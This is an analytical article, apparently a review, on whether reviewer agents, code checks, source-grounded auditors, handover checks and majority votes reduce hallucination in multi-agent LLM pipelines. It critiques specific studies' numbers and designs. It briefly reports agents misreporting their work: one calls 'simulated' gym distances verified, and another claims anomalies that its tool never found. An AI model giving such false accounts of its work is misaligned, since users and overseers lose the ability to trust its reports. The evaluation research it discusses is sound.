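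Gosmar and Dahl have withdrawn those percentages. The corrected mean scores are +0.0008 for the writer, −0.0392 after the first review and −0.1305 after the second. Since the starting value is almost zero, any percentage based on it is meaningless. Dividing the corrected change by that value would give an "improvement" of about 16,800%, although the texts have not changed.

The total fell on 302 of the 310 prompts, so the reviewers certainly changed something. The average changes in the four measures show what it was:

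(−0.015 + 0.020 − 0.75 − 0.83) ÷ 12 = −0.131

The first two numbers, the changes in C and G, nearly cancel, so disclaimers account for the entire gain. Gosmar and Dahl accept this in the revision and describe the result as stronger framing of speculative content rather than a proportional reduction in hallucination.

Framing a story as fiction has some value, since readers who know it is fiction won't be misled. But the disclaimers in this experiment aren't always true. The final answer about Avencord begins "Legend speaks of the grand Library of Avencord" and goes on to describe its alien writings and the discoveries that scholars made there. The rewritten claim is more cautious than the original but still false, because there is no such legend. A language model invented the library for the test.

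The comparison also favored the pipeline in two ways unrelated to review. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a single GPT-4o call might have produced a better answer without any reviewers. And the writer could have added disclaimers itself if its instructions had not forbidden them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this second problem in 2023. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to include all of them. Self-correction appeared to help, raising coverage from 53% to 61% in one set of results. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call covered 82%, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75%. The equivalent test here would be to tell GPT-4o to label fictional content and let it answer once.

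### The follow-up, with human readers

The same two researchers, Gosmar and Dahl, tested a revised pipeline in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability via Semantic Caching* (2026). They used Llama 3.1 for every agent, so the result can't come from the reviewer being a stronger model than the writer. Of the 310 prompts, 217 were realistic questions about uncertain topics and 93 asked for details of something invented, such as a World Health Organization trial that never took place. They again instructed the writer to sound confident and avoid disclaimers.

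The August 2026 revision gives these means, with all four measures now on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Draft | After first review | After second review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim density | 0.480 | 0.429 | 0.474 |
| Grounding references | 0.283 | 0.298 | 0.259 |
| Disclaimer frequency | 0.178 | 0.236 | 0.187 |
| Contextualization | 0.438 | 0.581 | 0.640 |
| Total score (lower is better) | +0.0123 | −0.0075 | −0.0080 |

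The total score improved by 0.0202, or 6.1% of its possible range. Contextualization accounted for 83.5% of that gain, while claim density barely changed overall. The first reviewer produced 97.7% of the improvement. The second added more context but also removed some disclaimers and brought back factual-sounding claims, so its changes nearly canceled out. These results give pipeline designers little reason to add a second reviewer.

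Three people also read the final answers to the 93 prompts about invented things. By majority, they judged that 10 answers still presented the invention as real, 56 denied it was real or said it couldn't be verified, and 27 discussed the general topic without addressing the invention. This is the most useful evidence in either study because it doesn't depend on using a model to identify disclaimers. But the readers' overall agreement was below the usual minimum for such work, and their individual estimates of the share of answers that presented the invention as real ranged from 6.5% to 19.4%. Some of them also had ties to the researchers.

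More importantly, nobody labeled the first drafts, so the finished pipeline's failure rate of 10 in 93 doesn't show how much review helped. Review would have helped a great deal if 60 of the 93 first drafts had presented the invention as real, but very little if only 12 had.

Gosmar and Dahl also had other models score the same texts with rewritten instructions. The original evaluator had found claim density almost flat, with a drop of 0.006, but under the new instructions the drop was 0.126 with Llama 3.1, 0.099 with Qwen 3 and 0.181 with Gemma 4. Review may therefore have removed more of the confident claims than the main result suggests. However, the density scores from Gemma and Qwen had no reliable relationship with the human labels, and a drop in density could reflect the loss of true claims as well as false ones.

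The judges' ratings also differed on the realistic questions. The original evaluator rated the answers as more open about uncertainty after review, while Gemma and Qwen rated them as less open. All of the judges rated the answers to the invented prompts as better after review. If Gemma's and Qwen's ratings are accurate, review improved the answers to obvious traps but slightly worsened the answers to questions that people are more likely to ask.

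The follow-up also tried to reduce the number of model calls with a semantic cache, which stores earlier outputs so the program can reuse them for similar inputs. Before each call, the program converted the input into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with those of stored inputs. If the similarity was at least 0.87 out of 1, the program returned the stored output instead of making the call. The cache replaced 444 of 930 calls (47.7%).

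That saving is probably higher than an ordinary service would see, because the prompts came from a few templates filled with different topics, so many were alike. A more elaborate two-level memory, which gives the paper part of its title, supplied none of the reused outputs. Gosmar and Dahl have not checked whether the reused answers suited their new questions, and these answers scored slightly worse than fresh ones. Caching is also not well suited to review, because two leaflets that differ only in a dose could easily be similar enough to match, and the second would then receive the text approved for the first.

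### One company's model drafts, another's reviews

In March 2026, Microsoft added a reviewer to Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes long reports with citations. In the new feature, called Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to a product roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). The company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a reviewer that checks the quality of sources, looks for gaps, requires a citation for every key claim and then produces an improved report.

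The headline result in Microsoft's announcement is that Researcher using Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than a rival product, Perplexity Deep Research, on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Perplexity's score came from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The two products differ in their search tools, prompts and models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether review caused the gain.

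A second comparison tests the effect of Critique much more directly. Microsoft also ran Researcher with a single model and no Critique, using the same judge, GPT-5.2. Critique raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58, all statistically significant differences. The gain in factual accuracy on this benchmark is therefore real, but it is small and well below the headline figure.

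Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review, because Critique also adds a second company's model and extra computation. Claude may be better at some of these tasks, so a report written by Claude alone might have shown the same gain. Microsoft could test this by having GPT review GPT's drafts and by giving the single-model version the same number of tokens.

The factual accuracy score in *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures mainly whether a report contains the facts that experts expected, rather than how much it hallucinates. Experts wrote a list of weighted criteria for each task. A report earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and loses points for every listed fault. On average, a task has 20.1 positive criteria for factual accuracy and only 0.4 negative ones. A report that includes all the expected facts and five invented statistics will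 therefore usually lose nothing on this measure unless the list mentions those statistics.

A reviewer that looks for gaps will do well on such a test, since filling a gap adds expected facts. This makes the report more useful, but the score could rise by 2.58 points even if the number of invented claims stayed the same or increased. Microsoft would need a claim-by-claim check like FActScore to find out.

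Researcher also has a mode called Council, which involves no rewriting. GPT and Claude each write a complete report on the same question, and another model summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Council is available only to members of an early-access program, according to Microsoft's support page. The announcement gives DRACO results only for Critique, so Council's effect on accuracy is unknown. Council's summary can draw attention to a fabricated claim that appears in only one report, but if both models make the same false claim, the summary will list it as a point of agreement.

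## What must an inspector be given to catch errors?

A quality inspector has to recognize errors, though it doesn't have to repair them. If a leaflet contains the sentence "Take metformin on an empty stomach," nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong. An inspector can catch the error only if its model has already learned the right advice or the pipeline supplies the clinic's fact sheet. Code can also compare the leaflet with the fact sheet if the comparison doesn't require interpreting meaning.

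### Judging without a source

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge answers with nothing to check them against. Each of 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, answered questions and judged answers from all 15. The 4,444 questions covered math, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers that the judging models didn't see.

Models that were better at answering the questions were generally better at judging the answers. One reason is that a judging model often works out its own solution and compares it with the answer. When models wrongly rejected correct answers to hard questions, their own working contained a mistake in 39% of cases. On hard problems, though, judging accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, improved little with ability. It leveled off at about 65% in math and stayed flat in the other subjects.

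Inspectors also tend to catch a smaller share of errors when the writer is a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison uses problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't just due to stronger models failing on harder questions. Strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, which is harder to spot than the contradictions and visible slips of weak models. The drop in detection also held for reasoning models. A clinic that upgrades its writer should therefore get fewer errors, but its inspector will probably catch a smaller share of them.

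A different approach is to look for signs of hallucination inside the model. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, built a system with three agents, which rephrase a question, select passages and write the answer. A small additional program, the critic, estimates the risk of hallucination from activity in the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The critic doesn't inspect answers once the system is in use. Its estimate is a penalty during training:

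reward = word overlap with the correct answer − 0.08 × estimated risk

With Qwen3-8B, an LLM judge found unsupported claims in 21.2% of the trained system's answers, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier multi-agent system. The improvement was smaller with two other models, at 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the critic. Jia and colleagues found that removing the critic lowered average word overlap (F1) from 49.0 to 46.4, but they report no hallucination rate for that version. On one of the three datasets, they also shuffled the critic's scores among the answers, which made the penalties essentially random. F1 was 44.4 with no critic, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones. About half of the gain in F1 therefore remained with shuffled scores, although shuffling reduced recall sharply.

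The critic can also penalize a system for accurately saying that its sources lack the answer. In one published example, the system was asked why a Russian grand duke's wife died. None of the selected passages gave the cause, so it answered "not mentioned." The critic rated this as high risk, and training penalized it. The reference answer was "stroke," so the reply counts as incorrect on the benchmark, but it isn't a hallucination. The critic had been trained on true and false answers to general questions without source documents, so its training data included no examples of a correct answer that reports a gap in the source.

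### Reading the source

An inspector with the fact sheet can list the leaflet's claims and look for each one in the sheet, or list the sheet's points and look for each one in the leaflet. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) found that the direction matters. Judges were given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference fully supported the candidate. In one dataset, half of the candidates covered only half of the reference's points. The table shows the share of these partial answers that each judge recognized as incomplete.

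| Instructions to the judge | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the candidate's claims and check each | 56% | 16% | 13% |
| Judge the whole answer against a rubric | 70% | 47% | 46% |
| List the reference's claims and check each | 95% | 87% | 75% |
| Make both lists | 80% | 61% | 52% |

The first method did badly on incomplete answers because every claim in them may be correct. Its instructions also didn't mention completeness, while the rubric did. The method did better on common misconceptions, where the candidate answer contradicts the reference. There it was at least as accurate as the rubric with all four judges tested on both.

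This suggests checking a leaflet's claims to find invented advice and the fact sheet's points to find missing warnings. Doing both in one call caught fewer omissions than checking the reference alone and used more tokens, so separate calls may work better. But the standard for completeness was strict. When Zhang labeled 60 items by hand using a more lenient standard, listing the candidate's claims did slightly better than the rubric.

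### Letting code do the comparison

Code applies the same rule every time and costs almost nothing to run. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations Using a Multi-Agent Framework* (2025) describes a code-based check for a call center, where a model tidies up transcripts of phone calls. The model may add punctuation and remove filler words, but it must not rephrase anything or give one speaker's words to the other. For each fragment, code finds the closest stretch of that speaker's original words and calculates

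similarity = 2K ÷ (length of the fragment + length of the original)

where K is the number of matching characters. If the similarity is below 80%, the model gets the fragment back for correction, at most twice. On 308 transcripts, the share of flagged fragments fell from 32.6% to 4.7% with Llama 3 8B and from 60.2% to 19.5% with Mistral 7B.

These are large reductions, but the same score triggered the corrections and measured their success. The test therefore shows that the models learned to satisfy the check, but it is weaker evidence about errors the check misses. It also has no budget-matched baseline, such as keeping the best of three independent attempts.

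Character matching suits this task because rephrasing is an error, but it would be dangerous for checking a leaflet. "Take one tablet without food" and "Take one tablet with food" are 94% similar, so the reversed instruction would pass easily, while a correct explanation in plainer words could fail. Code is more useful for questions with exact answers, such as whether a quotation appears in the fact sheet.

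### One broad inspector or several narrow ones

Splitting the inspection gives each agent a narrower question and fewer distractions. But it can add false alarms and conflicting reports, as with AgentCTG's inspectors. For example, one inspector might ask for an extra warning while another asks for a shorter leaflet.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all the criteria in a single call, on answers to medical and scientific questions. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. It made the small model Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, particularly on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list, but had much less effect on the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Separate calls helped the small model catch more failures but also led to more false alarms. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark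 for judges that handle images as well as text, also found a clear drop when GPT-4o judged all criteria together.

Newer models may not need the split. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same comparison on three inexpensive commercial models. They checked the results against about 5,000 human judgments, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues had used the majority opinion of three stronger models as the correct answer. Judging the whole list at once was more accurate than splitting it, by 1.5 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.3 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of this advantage came from one of the nine datasets, which contained essays by language learners. Without it, the differences were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, all within the range of chance. The single call also cost 45%, 44% and 18% less, respectively.

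The case for splitting therefore looks strongest when the inspector is a small model. But none of these comparisons holds spending equal, and no published experiment appears to compare several narrow inspectors with one broad inspector on the same budget. With Luna, the separate calls cost almost as much as two readings of the whole list.

### A procedure with quotations and a blind auditor

Pavlíček and colleagues do compare inspection with other ways of spending the same budget. Their November 2026 study tests a fact-checking procedure that combines source reading with checks by code:

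1. Two agents separately quote passages that they take to support or refute a claim. One looks for the strongest case, the other for counterevidence.
2. Code discards any quotation that doesn't occur in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the remaining quotations and decides whether they show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or settle nothing. It doesn't see who proposed a quotation or what the quotation was supposed to prove, because models tend to drift toward a judgment they have already seen.
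4. Code accepts a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes some further rules. It then derives the verdict from the accepted findings, or abstains if there are none.

The test used 300 real-world claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with conflicting evidence and 45 with too little evidence to decide. For each claim, every method received the same passages, usually eight, and could not search for more. These mixed evidence annotated by human fact-checkers with passages written for other claims.

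| Method | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, 9B model | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five readings by the 9B judge | 196 | 18,678 |
| Multi-role procedure alone, 9B model in every role | 164 | 17,244 |
| 9B judge, overruled only when the procedure reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |
| One judge, 27B model | 156 | 3,824 |

The vote scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the single judge, a model with 9 billion parameters (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). The procedure alone scored 7.3 points lower than the judge (2.0 to 12.7). Letting the procedure overrule the judge gained 3.0 points over the judge alone (0 to 6.0). This combination scored 0.3 points lower than the vote, with an interval from 4.0 points lower to 3.3 higher.

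The roles, then, were no more accurate than five readings by one model. They do leave a record of quotations that a person can inspect, which a vote doesn't. It's uncertain how good that record is, because nobody assessed whether the accepted quotations justified the verdicts. In an earlier test by the same team, the procedure corrected three verdicts, but the reasoning behind two of the corrected verdicts was faulty.

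That earlier test also shows that supplying the evidence helps. When the agents had to work from archived web pages and could search for more, the procedure used roughly 100,000 tokens per claim, and 8% to 11% of runs failed. When they were given prepared passages, at most 1% of runs failed (3 of 300).

### The price of caution

On its own, the procedure did worse than the judge because it abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, including 63 that the judge got right. When it reached a verdict, it was correct 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge. It also almost never returned "conflicting evidence," because that required the auditor to accept findings on both sides. It got none of the 45 conflicting claims right, though the judge got only seven.

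Most abstentions happened because the auditor found the quotations inconclusive, but the code caused some of them. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. The packet gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and in one run both proposers and the auditor agreed that these refuted the claim. A rule in the code meant to prevent careless comparisons blocked the finding because the auditor's comparison included a time period that the claim didn't mention. Every version of the procedure abstained on this claim, although single judges using three different models got it right.

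The 27B judge was 10 points less accurate than the 9B judge (interval 4.7 to 15.3), also mainly because of caution. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims instead of 93. One claim was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge and the human annotators accepted this as sufficient, but the 27B judge declined to decide.

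This doesn't show that larger models read less well. When the 27B judge reached a verdict other than "not enough information", it was correct 81% of the time, and its prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. The team had developed the prompts with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine and switched off their reasoning mode. The score also penalizes an unnecessary "not enough information" as much as a wrong verdict. A clinic might well prefer the cautious judge, since a delayed leaflet does less harm than a wrong one.

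### Changing the auditor

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave different models to different roles. Changing the size of the proposers' model altered whether the result was correct on 8% to 10% of claims, while changing the size of the auditor's model altered it on 19% to 20%. The auditor had more influence, but a larger auditor wasn't more reliable. With a 27B auditor and 9B proposers, 79% of decided verdicts were correct, compared with 81% when the sizes were reversed, a difference well within the uncertainty.

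Using an auditor from another model family didn't detectably help either. Replacing the 27B Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 164, but the interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 6.7. On claims that the 27B judge got wrong, 32 of the 59 verdicts reached with the Gemma auditor were also wrong, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. The two models seem to share many errors.

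These results differ from those of Zhou, Xu and colleagues, who found that better solvers were better checkers. The likely reason is that the auditor already has the evidence and must decide whether a quotation is sufficient rather than solve a problem. Its standard of proof can therefore matter more than its knowledge, so it makes sense to choose an auditor by testing it on similar evidence.

Overruling the judge also did some harm. With the 9B model in every role, the procedure corrected 16 of the judge's errors (a repair rate of 14%) but overturned 7 of its correct verdicts (a damage rate of 3.8%). That is a net gain for a judge that is right 62% of the time, but at the same rates the gain would disappear once the judge's accuracy reached about 79%. Across all six assignments of models to roles, the damage rate was between 3.8% and 5.1%, above the 2% limit the team had set before the experiment.

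### When the evidence is missing

For their test of abstention, Pavlíček and colleagues left only the passages written for other claims in each packet.

| Method | Claims decided without the annotated evidence |
| --- | --- |
| One judge, 9B model | 43 of 300 |
| Procedure, 9B model in every role | 38 of 300 |
| Procedure, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 25 of 300 |
| One judge, 27B model | 21 of 300 |

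The all-9B procedure decided on 1.7 percentage points fewer claims than the 9B judge, but the interval ran from 5.7 fewer to 2.0 more. With the 27B auditor, the reduction was clearer, at 6.0 points (2.7 to 9.3). Between 63% and 81% of the decisions matched the correct verdict, perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or the model had learned the answer in training.

Other verdicts had no real basis. One claim was that "being vegan for a year saves 365 animals." The packet included a passage from an unrelated fact-check that traced a different statement to a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the code's check, and the code returned the verdict "refuted."

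The same thing could happen with a leaflet if the clinic's files held fact sheets for two kinds of metformin tablet, because a dose quoted accurately from the wrong sheet would pass the quotation check. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest storing each passage with a note of its subject, but they haven't yet tested whether this prevents such errors.

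## At what point in the pipeline must the check happen?

Comparing a text with its source works only while the text still resembles the source. For example, one agent might extract a dose from the clinic's fact sheet, a second might summarize it, and a third might turn the summary into advice. If the extracted dose is wrong, it may reach the inspector as a phrase like "a moderate starting amount," which is much harder to check than a number.

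The ICML workshop paper *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates the problem with a report on Boeing. A researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. A writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning." The report is internally consistent, and the reviewer has no source documents. To find the error, the reviewer would have to trace the explanation to the growth rate, and the growth rate to a figure in Boeing's filings.

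### Planting errors in a chain of agents

Singh and Pawar built this four-agent chain with GPT-4o mini and gave it 140 questions about company filings. The researcher extracted figures from the filings, and each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it. Once the researcher had finished, code planted two or three errors per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing figure is 12.8% too high, which is outside this range, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the 346.)

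They then checked every stage for the planted errors in two ways. GPT-4o flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. Separately, code compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's text before they added the errors.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by code | Found by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
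| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both methods lost most ground when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The last step made little difference, since the reviewer mostly edited.

A stronger judge helps at the start of the chain. Given the researcher's text, Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of the errors and Llama 3 70B found 51.4%. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to spot than wrong percentages for nearly every model, because a cost 20% too high can still look plausible for a large company. Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for the judges, so these detection rates warrant some caution.

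The decline along the chain also has two possible causes. An error may become harder to recognize, or it may drop out because a writer with 300 to 500 words can't use every figure. In a later run without checks, this time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the planted number was present in 96.8% of cases at the first stage, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. So the 82 errors that neither method found in the final reports probably include some that were no longer there to find, although Singh and Pawar describe all of them as surviving undetected.

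### Checks at every handover

The Gemini chain was part of a test of where to put the check. One version had no checks, another ran a code-based check on the finished report, and the third ran the same check after each of the first three agents. When the check in the third version found a wrong figure, it passed a note with the correct one to the next agent.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
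| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. But the check at the end could only detect errors, because no later agent corrected the report and the pipeline didn't withhold reports that failed. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably random variation between runs, and the experiment compares correcting errors early with not correcting them at all.

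A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the writer with the right figures. In the first experiment, similar code still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, so sending the report back might have corrected many of them. Late corrections would take more work, however. Replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion at the first handover means changing one number, but at the end the writer would also have to correct the growth rate and drop the supply chain explanation.

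The survival figures may also undercount the remaining errors, because they appear to measure only whether the planted number itself is still in the text. A report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would then count as clean, even though it contains the kind of disguised error the study is about.

The corrections seem to have made the reports less coherent, which scored 3.93 for internal consistency with checks at every handover and 4.44 with a check at the end. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value, so false alarms were not the cause. In 87 cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest supplying the correct value more directly.

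It isn't clear how large this loss of quality is. Reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than those with no checks, even though the check didn't change the text. If chance can produce a difference of that size, a drop of 0.51 is hard to interpret. The scorer also had no reference answers, so it could give a high score to a fluent report built on a false figure.

### Multiplying the escape rates

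Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors will survive. If *s* is the share of errors that escape a check, then for the three handovers

survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The escape rates come from the share of planted errors that each check detected: 75.4% after the researcher, 51.7% after the analyst and 10.7% after the writer. The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the code missed because of rounding, unit changes or reformatting, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B."

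Those misses can't be the whole explanation, because the escape rates already include them. The larger problem is that multiplying the rates assumes each check misses errors independently of the others. If that were true, the three checks together would have detected 89.4% of the errors. They detected 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the check after the researcher detected alone. This is a shared error, because all three checks use the same code, and a number that the code can't match at one handover will usually get past it at the next.

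By this count, 23.1% of the errors escaped every check. The final survival rate was lower, probably because some of the escaped figures dropped out of the text without being corrected.

The rising escape rates are also weak evidence that errors become irreversible. By the time the writer finished, earlier corrections had reduced the share of planted numbers still present to 24.6%. If all the errors the last check flagged were still in the text, it caught about 43% of those remaining (10.7 ÷ 24.6), far more than its detection rate of 10.7% suggests.

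Singh and Pawar value the check after the researcher's step more than the other two combined, because it detects nearly every error that any of the three detects. But agents don't always apply a correction. After the analyst's step, the planted number was present in 70.2% of cases with checks and 92.2% without them, a gap of 22 points. After the writer's step, by which point a second check had repeated many of the corrections, the gap was 41 points. The second check found few new errors, but it seems to have got more of the known ones fixed.

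All these rates come from tests on a single straight chain, with planted numerical errors and a checker that held the reference answers. Singh and Pawar didn't test errors smaller than 5%, which a check that tolerates differences of 2% would often miss. A reliable fact sheet could give a clinic similar reference answers, but only for exact details such as doses.

### When later agents can see more

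Errors don't always grow along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three models take turns answering questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and nobody planted errors in the main experiment. The average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

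Tracking individual claims helps explain both changes. Of the tracked claims, 35.2% were hallucinations that the next agent corrected, 19.4% were hallucinations that it weakened, 21.3% were hallucinations that persisted, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. Another 3.8% were sound claims that the next agent damaged or needlessly removed, and 11.4% disappeared, so part of the improvement came from making fewer claims.

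The order of the models exaggerates the effect of position. The average scores for each model match those for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B last. The fall in the score could therefore reflect the change of model. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Both scores are lower than the roughly 0.42 it scored when it answered first, so the later position does seem to help.

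Agents can't correct an error in the source by looking at the original question. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow, using questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. In the leaflet pipeline, a wrong dose in the fact sheet would mislead both the writer and the inspector, so the fact sheet needs to be checked before any agent reads it.

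Yu and colleagues also tested where to add retrieved evidence. They measured how strongly each agent passed errors on, estimated the effect on the final answer, and used the results to choose one agent to receive the evidence. On all three models, this produced more accurate answers than giving the evidence to the agents at the start, and it used fewer tokens. Giving the evidence to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens. It was clearly more accurate with one model, but with the other two the difference was at most four points in either direction. The best place to intervene is therefore not always the beginning, although this experiment supplied evidence to agents and didn't test a separate check.

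### Where natural errors begin

Experimenters choose where planted errors start. To find where natural errors start, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a collection in which people had marked the decisive mistake. In those runs, the error that led to the failure typically appeared 18% of the way through.

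In 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, but agents rarely acted on it. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Unlike in the Boeing example, the evidence in these runs was still available.

Wang and colleagues also report that no response fully removed the error. That result follows largely from the study's design, since they studied only failures and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each one, so their data exclude errors that an agent had repaired. The labels also came from a language model. In the runs that had a human label, the model placed the error's origin within one step of that label 59% of the time.

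Successful runs give a better idea of how often agents recover. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied single agents doing programming tasks, with people making the final decision on every label. Among 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. But in 71% of the successful runs, the agent also made at least one error and recovered from it. Agents in successful runs responded to an error signal 92% of the time, compared with 37% in failed runs.

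Early checking is difficult without a clear standard to check against. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model monitor unfinished runs. Given only the task's name, it recognized just 18.2% of the runs that were already past recovery. Adding the main requirements raised this to 28.8%.

If the check waits until the end, the pipeline must also work out which agent should redo its work. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, had people label the first responsible step in runs with hallucinated answers. The best of 13 models identified that step in 41.1% of cases, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% in runs of up to five steps to 23.9% in runs of eleven or more. The cases were deliberately hard, because Liu and colleagues excluded any run on which four models had agreed. A check at each handover avoids much of this search because it examines one agent's work at a time.

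It can also create a measurement problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that a judge had penalized agents for reporting other agents' mistakes. Such a judge could count an inspector's note that "the draft wrongly says to take the tablet on an empty stomach" as a hallucination.

Some errors first appear in the last step, so no earlier check can catch them. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked a cooling machine's water flow for anomalies. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the agent writing the summary told the user it had found some. A check on the retrieved data would have passed, because the data were fine. To catch this error, the pipeline would have to compare the final answer with the tool's result.

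## When does a vote pick the true answer?

In a vote, the pipeline collects several answers and code releases the most common one, without searching any of them for errors. This requires no fact sheet or inspector, but it works only if the voters agree on right answers more often than on wrong ones.

Suppose five voters must decide whether patients should take metformin with food or without it. Each voter is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

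(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four voters are right. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 31.7%. The general rule is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it, if an odd number of independent voters choose between two answers and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

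The margin also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in:

1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)ᵈ)

The chance that a vote is right depends on each voter's accuracy and the winner's lead. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. A pipeline could avoid some errors by abstaining on narrow votes.

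All of this assumes independence. Now let the five voters share a single answer in 60% of cases, perhaps because they run on the same model, and vote independently in the rest. If the shared answer is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right in

(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.837) = 0.755

or 75.5% of cases. The gain has shrunk from 13.7 points to 5.5. Adding voters can't push accuracy above 82%, because even an infinite panel would still be wrong in 30% of the shared cases.

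### Asking one model many times

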